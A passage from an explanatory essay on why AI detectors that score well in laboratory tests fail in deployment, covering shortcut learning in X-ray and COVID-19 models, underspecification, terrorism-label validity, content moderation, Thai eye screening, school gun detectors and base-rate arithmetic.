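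Researchers trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced it most highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

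This proves that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three networks. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the laboratory score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the detector worse.

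A detector trained and used in a single hospital might still have the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its inpatient ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

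### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly in that data.

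They rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For an external test, they used images from the Valencia region of Spain. Their networks did very well on withheld images from the first dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

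DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. They also considered whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, since patients in journal figures tend to have visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

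They then looked for the cues in three ways. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score, highlighted the lungs but also left-right markers, arrows and the corners of the image. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, changed the lungs but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Finally, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image by hand. This raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and reduced the odds for the positive image by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect in nearly all of 1,000 trials. These results come from a single pair of images, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

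An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back, at hospitals that were not in the training data. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals but not how much of the rest was due to shortcuts.

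The damage to patients was probably small. DeGrave told his university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was likely rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them for an unclear purpose. Better data may help models avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that try to separate positive from negative images using a single irrelevant property. They succeeded with sharpness and with contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but with none of the tested properties in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

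### Equal scores, different detectors

In the logo example, the detector that does worse in deployment scores higher on the held-out test. In other cases, both detectors get the same test score. Suppose threatening speech had been as reliable as the logo, with each cue right for 95% of the videos. One training run might produce a detector that relies on the logo, and another might produce one that relies on speech. Both would score 95% on the test, but in deployment the logo detector would score 50% and the speech detector 95%.

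D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics, which has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ individually. Growth is 0.2 per day with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days, and also with $\beta = 0.7$ per day and $D = 2$ days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

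To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model under conditions that the held-out test leaves out:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
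|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their held-out scores gave little indication of which copy would do best on the pixelated images. In the bottom rows, unusual settings and changes in brightness lowered every copy's accuracy by a similar amount, which is closer to the pattern Miller and colleagues found for many natural shifts.

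Random seeds also affected which shortcuts a model used. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Using sentences where grammar alone settled the answer, they then measured how strongly each version associated "she" or "he" with particular professions. Across the 100 versions, the correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In another experiment, two detectors of eye disease had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in their training data but very different calibration on a fifth.

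Two detectors of terrorist content could be equally accurate on an agency's archive even if one relies on what people say and the other on where the archive got its files. A larger held-out test would not help the agency choose between them, because it would only give a more precise estimate of their expected error on the training distribution, which is the same for both. The agency would have to test them on cases in which the two cues disagree.

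### Shortcuts in language and vision-language models

Larger models still use shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested image-and-text models on medical questions chosen because they cannot be answered from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images. Without them, most of the models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. The paper suggests that the models had memorised some questions or learned which answers tend to be correct. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, which is surely better behaviour for a doctor's assistant, so it scored only 3.4%.

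*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images* (2025) gave four models 60 Italian medical questions with the wrong images, and most kept surprisingly high accuracy. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model that received only the questions outscored two that also received the X-rays. One set of questions covered only findings that were present, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would have done well on it.

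These results partly reflect flaws in the tests. *MMGist* (2026) found that models could answer 51% of the questions in MMMU, a widely used test of expert knowledge, without the images. Some of those answers may come from legitimate general knowledge, and a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is available. But a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can interpret images, which software must do to find weapons on camera.

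Language models can also use grammatical patterns as shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models learned to associate these patterns with particular topics, and did worse when a familiar pattern appeared with a different topic. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because outsiders cannot confirm what data those models were trained on. It did not test reasoning models.

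### Ten positives and a thousand features

Terrorism datasets can also contain coincidental cues. In *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) argue that attackers differ so much in motive, planning and communication that a detector needs many features about each person. As features are added, more of them will match the labels by chance, and Verhelst and colleagues give shoe size as an example. Adding examples usually reduces this problem, and police can do that for car theft, but an agency can only label a terrorist it has already identified. Watchlists would supply more names, but Verhelst and colleagues note that the lists include many innocent people.

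They offer an argument and no experiment, but a count shows how strong the effect can be. Take ten terrorists and a large population of harmless people, and give everyone 1,000 meaningless yes-or-no features by tossing a coin for each. The chance that all ten terrorists have a given feature is 1 in 1,024, so about one feature in the thousand will be common to all of them. The expected number of features that at least eight of the ten share is

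$$1000 \times \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 55.$$

A detector could score each person by how many of those 55 features they have. The ten terrorists average about 45, because the features were selected to fit them, and harmless people average 27 or 28. If the detector flags scores of 38 or more, it will usually catch all ten terrorists and flag only about one harmless person in 300. An eleventh terrorist has each feature with probability one half, just as a harmless person does, so the detector has only about a 1 in 300 chance of flagging him.

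Real features overlap, so 1,000 of them offer fewer independent chances for a coincidence than 1,000 coin tosses do, and developers can penalise models that use too many. Unlike the logo, this problem can also show up in a held-out test, because the withheld terrorists will not share the coincidental features. But the test needs enough withheld terrorists. If an agency withholds three of its ten and the detector flags two, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%. And if analysts choose the 55 features using all ten terrorists before withholding any, the withheld terrorists will share those features and the test will miss the problem.

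### Classifying quotations by terrorists

In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such people by what they say. The team works for QinetiQ, a British defence company, and proposes software that would follow a person's public statements and alert analysts to signs of extremism. The paper appeared online in 2025 but has a copyright date of 2020–2021, so its methods are older than the publication date suggests.

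The data are 839 quotations from Wikiquote, a public collection. The 48 speakers are terrorists, extremists, British and European politicians, and Muslim campaigners against violence. Three colleagues labelled each quotation without seeing who had said it. They classed 681 as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. A pretrained network then turned each quotation into 512 numbers, and a standard classifier learned to separate the classes.

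Lane and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, a held-out test that uses each tenth of the data in turn as the test set. The detector of terrorist quotations had a sensitivity of 97%, a false-positive rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.97. A second detector, which separated extremist from centrist quotations, had a sensitivity of 81% and an AUROC of 0.91. A single classifier that sorted quotations into all three classes identified only 47% of the extremist quotations correctly and mislabelled 43% of them as terrorist.

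The 97% sensitivity was measured on 28 quotations, so the model probably missed one of them. Even if the quotations were independent, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 82%. They are not independent, because the proportions Lane and colleagues report imply that only about five of the 48 people counted as terrorists and that those five supplied nearly all 28 quotations.

This means the detector could use the speaker's identity as a shortcut. Lane and colleagues describe dividing the data by quotation and report no test in which they withheld everything a person had said. If a man has six quotations in the data, a random split into tenths has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of putting the other five in the same tenth as the one being tested. The detector has therefore nearly always trained on other statements by the man it is tested on. It could score well by recognising how Osama bin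 Laden, one of the five men, tended to speak.

Lane and colleagues included the campaigners so that the detector would not treat all talk of Islam as a sign of terrorism. This was a sensible precaution against topic cues, but they do not report how often the detector wrongly flagged the campaigners. Hiding the speakers' names prevented the names from influencing the human raters, but a classifier could still learn a speaker's style.

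Their analysis of the vocabulary shows that topic cues were available. The words most typical of centrist quotations concerned British politics, and those most typical of extremist quotations included references to American politics, because some of the extremists were American. The terrorist quotations stood out for references to the twin towers and other places that terrorists had attacked. These word counts do not prove that the final detector, which used the 512 numbers, relied on the same cues. If it did, the references to past attacks would be like the ink on the skin-cancer photographs, because someone who has not yet carried out an attack cannot refer to his own.

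It would be better to train the detector on all but one speaker, test it on the speaker left out, and repeat this for each speaker. Lane and colleagues could do this with the data they already have, but it would cover only about five terrorists, all well known enough to have a Wikiquote page.

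## Labels, definitions and the place of use

Testing Lane and colleagues' detector on new speakers would show whether it had learned more than the style of a few famous men, but not whether it can find terrorists. Its labels record what three colleagues thought of each quotation, and software that reproduced their opinions perfectly might still not help predict who will turn to violence.

A detector can pass laboratory tests and fail in real-world use without any distribution shift or shortcut. The posts it classifies in deployment may be just like those it trained on, and it may apply its labels correctly, but the labels don't mean what the buyer thinks. In other cases the labels are fine, but the developers tested only the software, not the cameras, staff and procedures around it.

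### Correct answers to a different question

The invented detector of extremist posts picked out 475 of the 500 test posts labelled "extremist" and 10 of the 500 labelled "harmless". Suppose the annotators were in a hurry and labelled a post extremist whenever it showed a banned group's flag. On a careful reading, 100 of the 500 posts they labelled extremist are news reports or posts condemning the group. The detector also learned to rely on the flag, so it picked out 95 of those 100.

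| | Measured against the labels | Measured against a careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 17.5% |
| Precision | 98% | 78% |

In fact, 600 of the posts are harmless, and the detector flags 105 of them. The held-out test cannot reveal these errors because the same annotators labelled its posts by the same rule. The company could double the test set or add posts from another platform and still see excellent scores, as long as the annotators kept looking for the flag. Somebody has to recheck a sample of the posts to determine what each one actually is.

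The flag label has poor construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a label or score measures what it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long argued about whether intelligence tests measure intelligence. "Terrorism" is at least as hard to define as "intelligence", as the best-known collection of terrorism data shows.

### What the main database counts as terrorism

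Many researchers who model attacks take their labels from the Global Terrorism Database, a list of more than 200,000 incidents since 1970. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, maintains it. Under the rules in START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), every incident must have three attributes:

- Someone did it intentionally.
- It involved violence or an immediate threat of violence, against people or property.
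- The perpetrators were not acting for a state.

It must also meet at least two of three further criteria:

- It aimed at a political, economic, religious or social goal. Profit alone does not count.
- There is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to more people than the immediate victims.
- It fell outside legitimate warfare, in that it targeted non-combatants.

The two-out-of-three rule admits different kinds of events. An ambush of soldiers can qualify if the attackers had a political goal and wanted to intimidate a wider public, and so can an attack on shoppers with no known political goal. START's coders record which criteria each incident meets so that users can filter the list by their own definition. If the coders suspect that an incident was really insurgency or ordinary crime, they usually include it and flag it "Doubt Terrorism Proper". Many incidents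 from before 1998 have no value for this flag, so a developer who removes the doubtful cases will filter recent decades more strictly than the 1970s.

This flexibility suits a database that serves researchers who disagree, but it causes problems when a developer turns the list into a yes-or-no label. Two gangs might set off identical bombs in the same market, one to extort money and the other to bring down the government, and only the second attack would clearly belong in the database. A model given only the place, date and surroundings cannot distinguish the two attacks.

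The database also leaves out plots that end before the attackers set out. An incident counts only if they are "out the door", so planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies are not enough. The database has no entry for a conspirator whom police arrest while he is buying chemicals, though an agency would want a detector to find people like him. START tells users not to use the data to support background investigations on individuals.

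Some negative labels may be wrong, because a month is recorded as having no attack whenever no qualifying report reached the coders. START begins with over a million news articles a day on every subject. Keyword filters reduce these to about 400,000 a month, machine-learning software narrows them further, and staff read between 8,000 and 16,000. At least one high-quality source must document each incident, and START acknowledges that its coverage is conservative where such sources are scarce. A month with an attack in a district with no independent press can therefore be labelled as having none, and a model that correctly predicted the attack would be scored as wrong.

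The way events are recorded has also changed. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff recorded events as they happened until 1997, reconstructed the years from 1998 to 2007 afterwards, and then returned to recording in real time. New software improved coverage from 2012. START warns that jumps in the number of attacks at these dates may partly reflect the changes in method, and asks modellers to adjust for them. Nearly all of 1993 is missing because the index cards were lost. The data set ends in 2020 because START lost its funding after collecting only part of the data for 2021. A model trained on it today therefore has no labels from the past five years.

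Terrorism databases can give very different totals for the same year. HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism* compares two counts for 2022. The Global Terrorism Index recorded 3,955 incidents and 6,701 deaths, while the GRID database recorded 7,341 incidents and 21,943 deaths. HSToday attributes the gap mainly to differences in definitions and data collection. How accurate the same forecasts appear could therefore depend on which database is used to score them.

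### Yee's argument against classifying terrorists

In *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025), Yee, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, uses difficulties like these to argue against most machine learning in counterterrorism. His argument has three parts.

Yee begins with construct legitimacy, which is whether a concept is sound enough to measure. He thinks terrorism usually isn't. He cites a review of more than 100 definitions, which found that they shared, at most, the production of violence, and a 2014 Saudi law that treated calls for atheism as terrorism. Two people who know every fact about a bombing may still disagree about whether it was terrorism, because they disagree about whether the cause was legitimate or how much violence the word requires. A developer has to use some definition, and in practice the people who label the data decide what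 counts as terrorism.

Yee gives the example of American drone strikes before 2012, when officials routinely left men and boys of military age out of the count of civilian dead and so treated them as combatants by default. If developers tested a targeting model against such records, it would appear to make few mistakes, because nearly every man it selected would be recorded as a combatant.

Criterion validity is agreement with other measures that researchers already accept. Yee's evidence about it is weaker. He concludes that models built on similar data give conflicting results, because one had a reported accuracy of 95% and another had a false-positive rate as high as 21%. But the first model predicted which type of weapon attackers used and the second predicted where attacks would happen, so their error rates can differ without contradicting each other. The two totals for 2022 support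 his point better, since both are presented as counts of terrorism in the same year.

He makes a stronger point about a gap in the Global Terrorism Database, which doesn't identify the perpetrators of nearly half the attacks between 2002 and 2019. A model that links attackers' characteristics to attacks can learn only from the rest, and people who get caught or claim responsibility may well differ from those who do neither.

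The last part of the argument concerns construct validity proper, which is whether a measure matches the concept it is supposed to measure and continues to do so. During the French Revolution, "terrorism" referred to violence by the government. A model trained on labels from that period would miss nearly everything the word covers now. The example is far-fetched, but Yee thinks the meaning can also drift within a few years. The result resembles concept shift, with the added complication that when a model's forecasts start to fail, its developers may be unable to tell whether attackers have changed their behaviour or analysts have changed how they use the word.

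Yee concludes that agencies should use machine learning at most to identify particular people whom they already consider terrorists, not to pick out unknown members of a general class or to forecast attacks. Searching camera footage for Osama bin Laden, for example, requires no theory of terrorism. But Yee's own examples show that even this use has limits. Nexus 7, an American military tool for tracking known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70% accurate. A label can also be wrong when it is only a person's name and involves no disputed concept. A whistleblower described analysts finding out months or years later that the phone they had linked to a target belonged to the target's mother.

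A developer could argue that most useful tools don't need a general concept of terrorism. An airport wants to find bombs, a platform may want to find videos produced by one named organisation, and a police force may want to know which districts will face car bombs next month. People can agree on those labels in nearly every case. Courts convict people of terrorism even though scholars disagree about what the word means, because a statute settles which definition applies.

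Yee concedes much of this. He accepts the term in narrow contexts and would allow a system that stays separate from agencies with other definitions. This weakens his general rule against forecasting, because a forecast of car bombs doesn't rely on the concept he objects to. Such a forecast may fail for lack of data, but that is a different objection. A narrow definition does, however, limit what a test result shows. Finding 95% of one group's official videos doesn't show what share of all terrorist videos a detector finds, and sellers can easily blur the two figures in a brochure.

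Tightening the definition also helps least with the hardest task, finding unknown dangerous people. An agency wants to find people who will attack, but its labels mark people who have already attacked or whom an official has put on a list. A tighter definition will not make these two groups the same.

### One picture with several uses

Content moderation applies a clearer rule, but the same material can break it or comply with it depending on how it is used. A militant group posts a photograph of an armed fighter to attract recruits. A newspaper prints it above a report on the group, a satirist adds a mocking caption, and a lawyer keeps a copy because the fighter's face and the building behind him help prove a war crime.

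Suppose people post that photograph 1,000 times, 700 times to recruit and 300 times for some legitimate purpose. Software that sees only the photograph has to treat all 1,000 posts alike. If it leaves them up, it misses 700 violations, and if it removes them, it takes down 300 legitimate posts. More training cannot help. When a share $q$ of the posts with a given image break the rules, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach from the image alone is

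$$\min(q,\, 1-q),$$

which here is 30%.

Wrongful removals can destroy evidence. Videos that fighters make to celebrate a killing are an obvious target for removal, but they are sometimes the best evidence against the killers. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social-media posts that its own reports had cited as evidence of abuses and found that about 11% were no longer available. Uploaders may have deleted some of these, so 11% is an upper limit on the share that platforms removed.

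A shared name led to another error in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem and one of the holiest places in Islam. An armed group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, is named after it. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct, reported in 2022 that a contractor's employee had taken terms from a US Treasury list and added the mosque's hashtag to a block list, which hid it from search results. A person made that mistake, but a classifier whose labels came from the same list could have learned it. BSR also found that Meta wrongly acted against Arabic content more often than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none for Hebrew.

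Language models can read a caption, the replies and the platform's written rules along with the image, which should help. If 680 of the 700 recruiting posts have a caption praising the fighter, and 20 of the 300 legitimate ones do too, a model that flags only the posts with praise makes 40 errors, compared with 300 if it flags every post.

Reading the text of a post helps a model only if the text is there and means what it seems to mean. A satirist may copy the praise in propaganda word for word, and someone uploading a video from a war zone may write nothing. These posts often differ from propaganda because of a fact about the account or about what happened that day, which no model can find in the post itself. In an ordinary test where 95% of the posts with a militant's photograph are propaganda, a model could ignore every caption, label all of those posts propaganda, and be right about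 95% of them. A platform that wants to measure the benefit of context should therefore test its model on the same images in several uses.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Even a good model with sound labels can fail if the clinic, school or police station can't supply what it needs. Google ran into this problem in Thailand with a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

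Google had tested the model on images from the country where it would be used. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. But the test included only "gradable" images, meaning those clear enough to assess.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. They were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. To protect the system's accuracy, Google had designed it to reject images below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of all images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some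 nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and slow connections delayed screening at several clinics. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

The model could have been as accurate on clear images as published throughout. To see how much the rejections matter, consider an invented example in which 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, have one photograph each. On clear images, the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If every image is clear, it refers 90 sick patients and 45 healthy ones, or 135 in all. If it rejects 21% of the images regardless of disease, it refers about 107 patients because of a result and another 210 because it has no result. The total is then about 317, more than twice as many, and two-thirds of those patients travel because the system rejected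 their photograph.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the developers for not learning how the clinics worked before deployment, and argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. This criticism seems right about the lighting and internet connections, which anyone could have noticed on a visit. The quality threshold is less clearly a mistake, since a model that guesses at blurred images may miss disease. The harm came from combining a cautious threshold with automatic referral, and the referral rule could be changed without changing the model. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a revised procedure in which specialists review the ungradable images first.

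The system helped when it worked. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and worked even better with the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a prospective study of a deep-learning system for the same disease, finds that the data support the system's robustness but leave questions about its effect on care. Google has since found partners to seek approval for its model in India and Thailand.

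### Two alarms at American schools

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed one student and wounded another before shooting himself. The school was running Omnilert software that searches live camera footage for guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the software did not detect the pistol. Omnilert says the school had cameras there, but the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running the detector.

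If that is correct, the detector's sensitivity had no bearing on what happened, because the software never received a picture of the gun. For a camera system to stop an attack, several things have to go right in turn:

$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{confirmed}).$$

A laboratory test on pictures of guns estimates only $P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{seen})$, the probability that the detector flags a gun that a camera sees. Suppose a suitable camera sees the gun in 40% of attacks, the detector flags 95% of those guns, staff confirm 95% of correct alerts, and help arrives in time in 25% of confirmed cases. The system then stops about 9% of attacks. Improving the detector to 99% would raise that to only about 9.4%, while running it on enough cameras to see the gun in 60%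 of attacks would raise it to about 13.5%. Omnilert now recommends switching the detector on for every eligible camera where feasible.

Speed would have been a problem in Nashville too. According to a claim reported by Undark, this type of system takes less than five seconds from capturing an image to sending officers. An alert five seconds after the first shot would have left 12 seconds for someone to reach the cafeteria. Critics of the school's security argue that ordinary metal detectors at the door, which the school lacked, would probably have found the gun. But entry scanners can miss weapons too. In Utica, New York, in 2022, a student carried a hunting knife in his backpack through another company's AI-enhanced scanners and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate.

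In October 2025, Omnilert's software made the opposite error at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when it mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district's security staff cancelled the alert after reviewing it and seeing that there was no weapon. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student before they established that he was unarmed.

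In a laboratory, this would count as one false positive among many. The human reviewers, whom vendors offer as the safeguard against false positives, made the right decision. The failure lay in what the principal knew when she made the call. A more accurate detector would make such alarms rarer. A school could also forbid staff to call the police before the reviewers confirm an alert, although that would delay the response to a real attack.

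Companies often respond to doubts about their products by citing the number of successes. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes a false alarm over a bag of crisps alongside another district's system, which identified six real firearms. The six finds may have been valuable, but neither count shows how many guns the software missed or how many false alarms staff had to deal with.

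*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in safety claims about self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes, so the number of crashes is a poor measure of safety until someone divides it by the miles and accounts for the roads. The equivalent figures for school cameras would be the number of guns that passed through, which nobody knows, and the hours of footage without a gun, which the companies hold. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that researchers don't yet know how well they work in the real world.

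### When people have to use the answer

The value of a system that gives advice depends on what people ask it and what they do with the reply. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but that when volunteers consulted them, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how the volunteers phrased their questions. Test cases include the relevant facts, but a person with a headache has to guess which facts to mention and may leave out an important one.

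The same gap affects estimates of how dangerous chatbots are, including whether they could help untrained people make biological weapons. A model's score on written biology questions is weak evidence about this, because a novice also has to ask the right questions, follow the answers and carry out delicate work by hand. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models and others with only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

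These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial provides little information about small or moderate effects. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the language-model group. The models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Novices with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

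The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence about people with some training, who might get more out of the same answers. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, more than half a year old when the results appeared, so the trial cannot show what a novice could do with the more capable models that followed.

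## Rare targets and false alarms

Even a detector with sound labels, no shortcuts and a well-run setting can produce almost nothing but false alarms if targets are much rarer in deployment than in the test. Half of the 1,000 posts in the invented test were extremist. A real platform might have one extremist post in 100,000, and terrorists are even rarer in the population of most countries. A developer who knows the base rate can calculate in advance how many of the alarms will be false. The effect of a shortcut or a new camera can seldom be calculated in advance.

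### Precision at a realistic base rate

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Among $N$ cases there are $N\pi$ targets, and the detector flags $N\pi s$ of them. There are $N(1-\pi)$ harmless cases, and it flags $N(1-\pi)f$ of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

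This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of a flag given a target into the probability of a target given a flag. The invented detector had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On 10 million posts, it would give these results:

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 4,750,000 | 100,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 198,000 | 32% |
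| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 199,800 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 199,998 | 0.05% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, but in the last row only about one flag in 2,100 is correct. Real platforms also differ in how common violent threats are. At the rates Chen and colleagues found, the same error rates would give a precision of 43% on Parler and 5% on Reddit.

Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives a form of the rule that is easier to use:

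$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last factor is the odds that a post is extremist before the detector scores it. A flag multiplies those odds by $s/f$, here 47.5. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a flag lowers the odds against the post being extremist from about 100,000 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1, so the post is still almost certainly harmless.

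Better sensitivity hardly helps. A detector that caught every extremist post would raise 100 true alarms instead of 95, with the same 200,000 false ones. With 95 true alarms, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about one in 105,000 for half of all alarms to be true.

A test with 500 harmless posts cannot show whether a detector is that good. If the detector wrongly flags none of $n$ harmless posts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$. A perfect record on 500 posts is thus consistent with a rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless posts. To demonstrate a rate below one in 105,000, the company would need to test about 315,000 harmless posts with no false alarms, and annotators would need to have labeled all of them correctly.

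A model's scores can also mislead. If a model is calibrated on a balanced collection, a score of 0.99 means that a post in that collection has a 99% chance of being extremist. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the same score means a chance of about 0.1%. Developers can correct the scores if they know the base rate, but the person reading them may not know whether anyone has. Wall (2021), in *The Robots Will Not Save Us*, warns that American police do not normally learn to interpret confidence scores, which makes them more likely to act on false positives.

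### Searching a population for terrorists

The problem is worst when an agency searches for dangerous people. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the number of new jihadist terrorists in the West at about three a year for every 100 million people. Suppose a country of 100 million screens everybody once a year with a detector that has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will probably flag all three terrorists, but it will also flag about a million other people, so about one flag in 337,000 will be correct. For one flag in ten to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 27 people in the whole country.

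Sageman's figure counts only newcomers to one movement. An agency would also want to find terrorists from other movements, such as the far right, and people who became terrorists in earlier years. But even with a hundred times as many targets, the same detector would raise more than 3,000 false alarms for each real one.

The false alarms would be concentrated among open sympathisers. Sageman argues that indicators drawn from terrorism research pick out these people, who he says never turn to violence unless state agents entrap them. Suppose the country has 10,000 open sympathisers, including all three future terrorists, and the detector flags every sympathiser and nobody else. It has a sensitivity of 100%, a false-positive rate of 0.01% and an AUROC above 0.9999. It still flags 9,997 people who will never attack anyone, and it cannot tell them apart from the three who will. Its AUROC is high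 almost entirely because it separates sympathisers from the rest of the country, which an agency could do without it.

According to Sageman, pursuing these people takes resources away from real threats and leads to unfair harassment and even prosecution. He thinks scholars whose research helps produce the indicators have a moral duty to explain the base rate to the officials who use those indicators.

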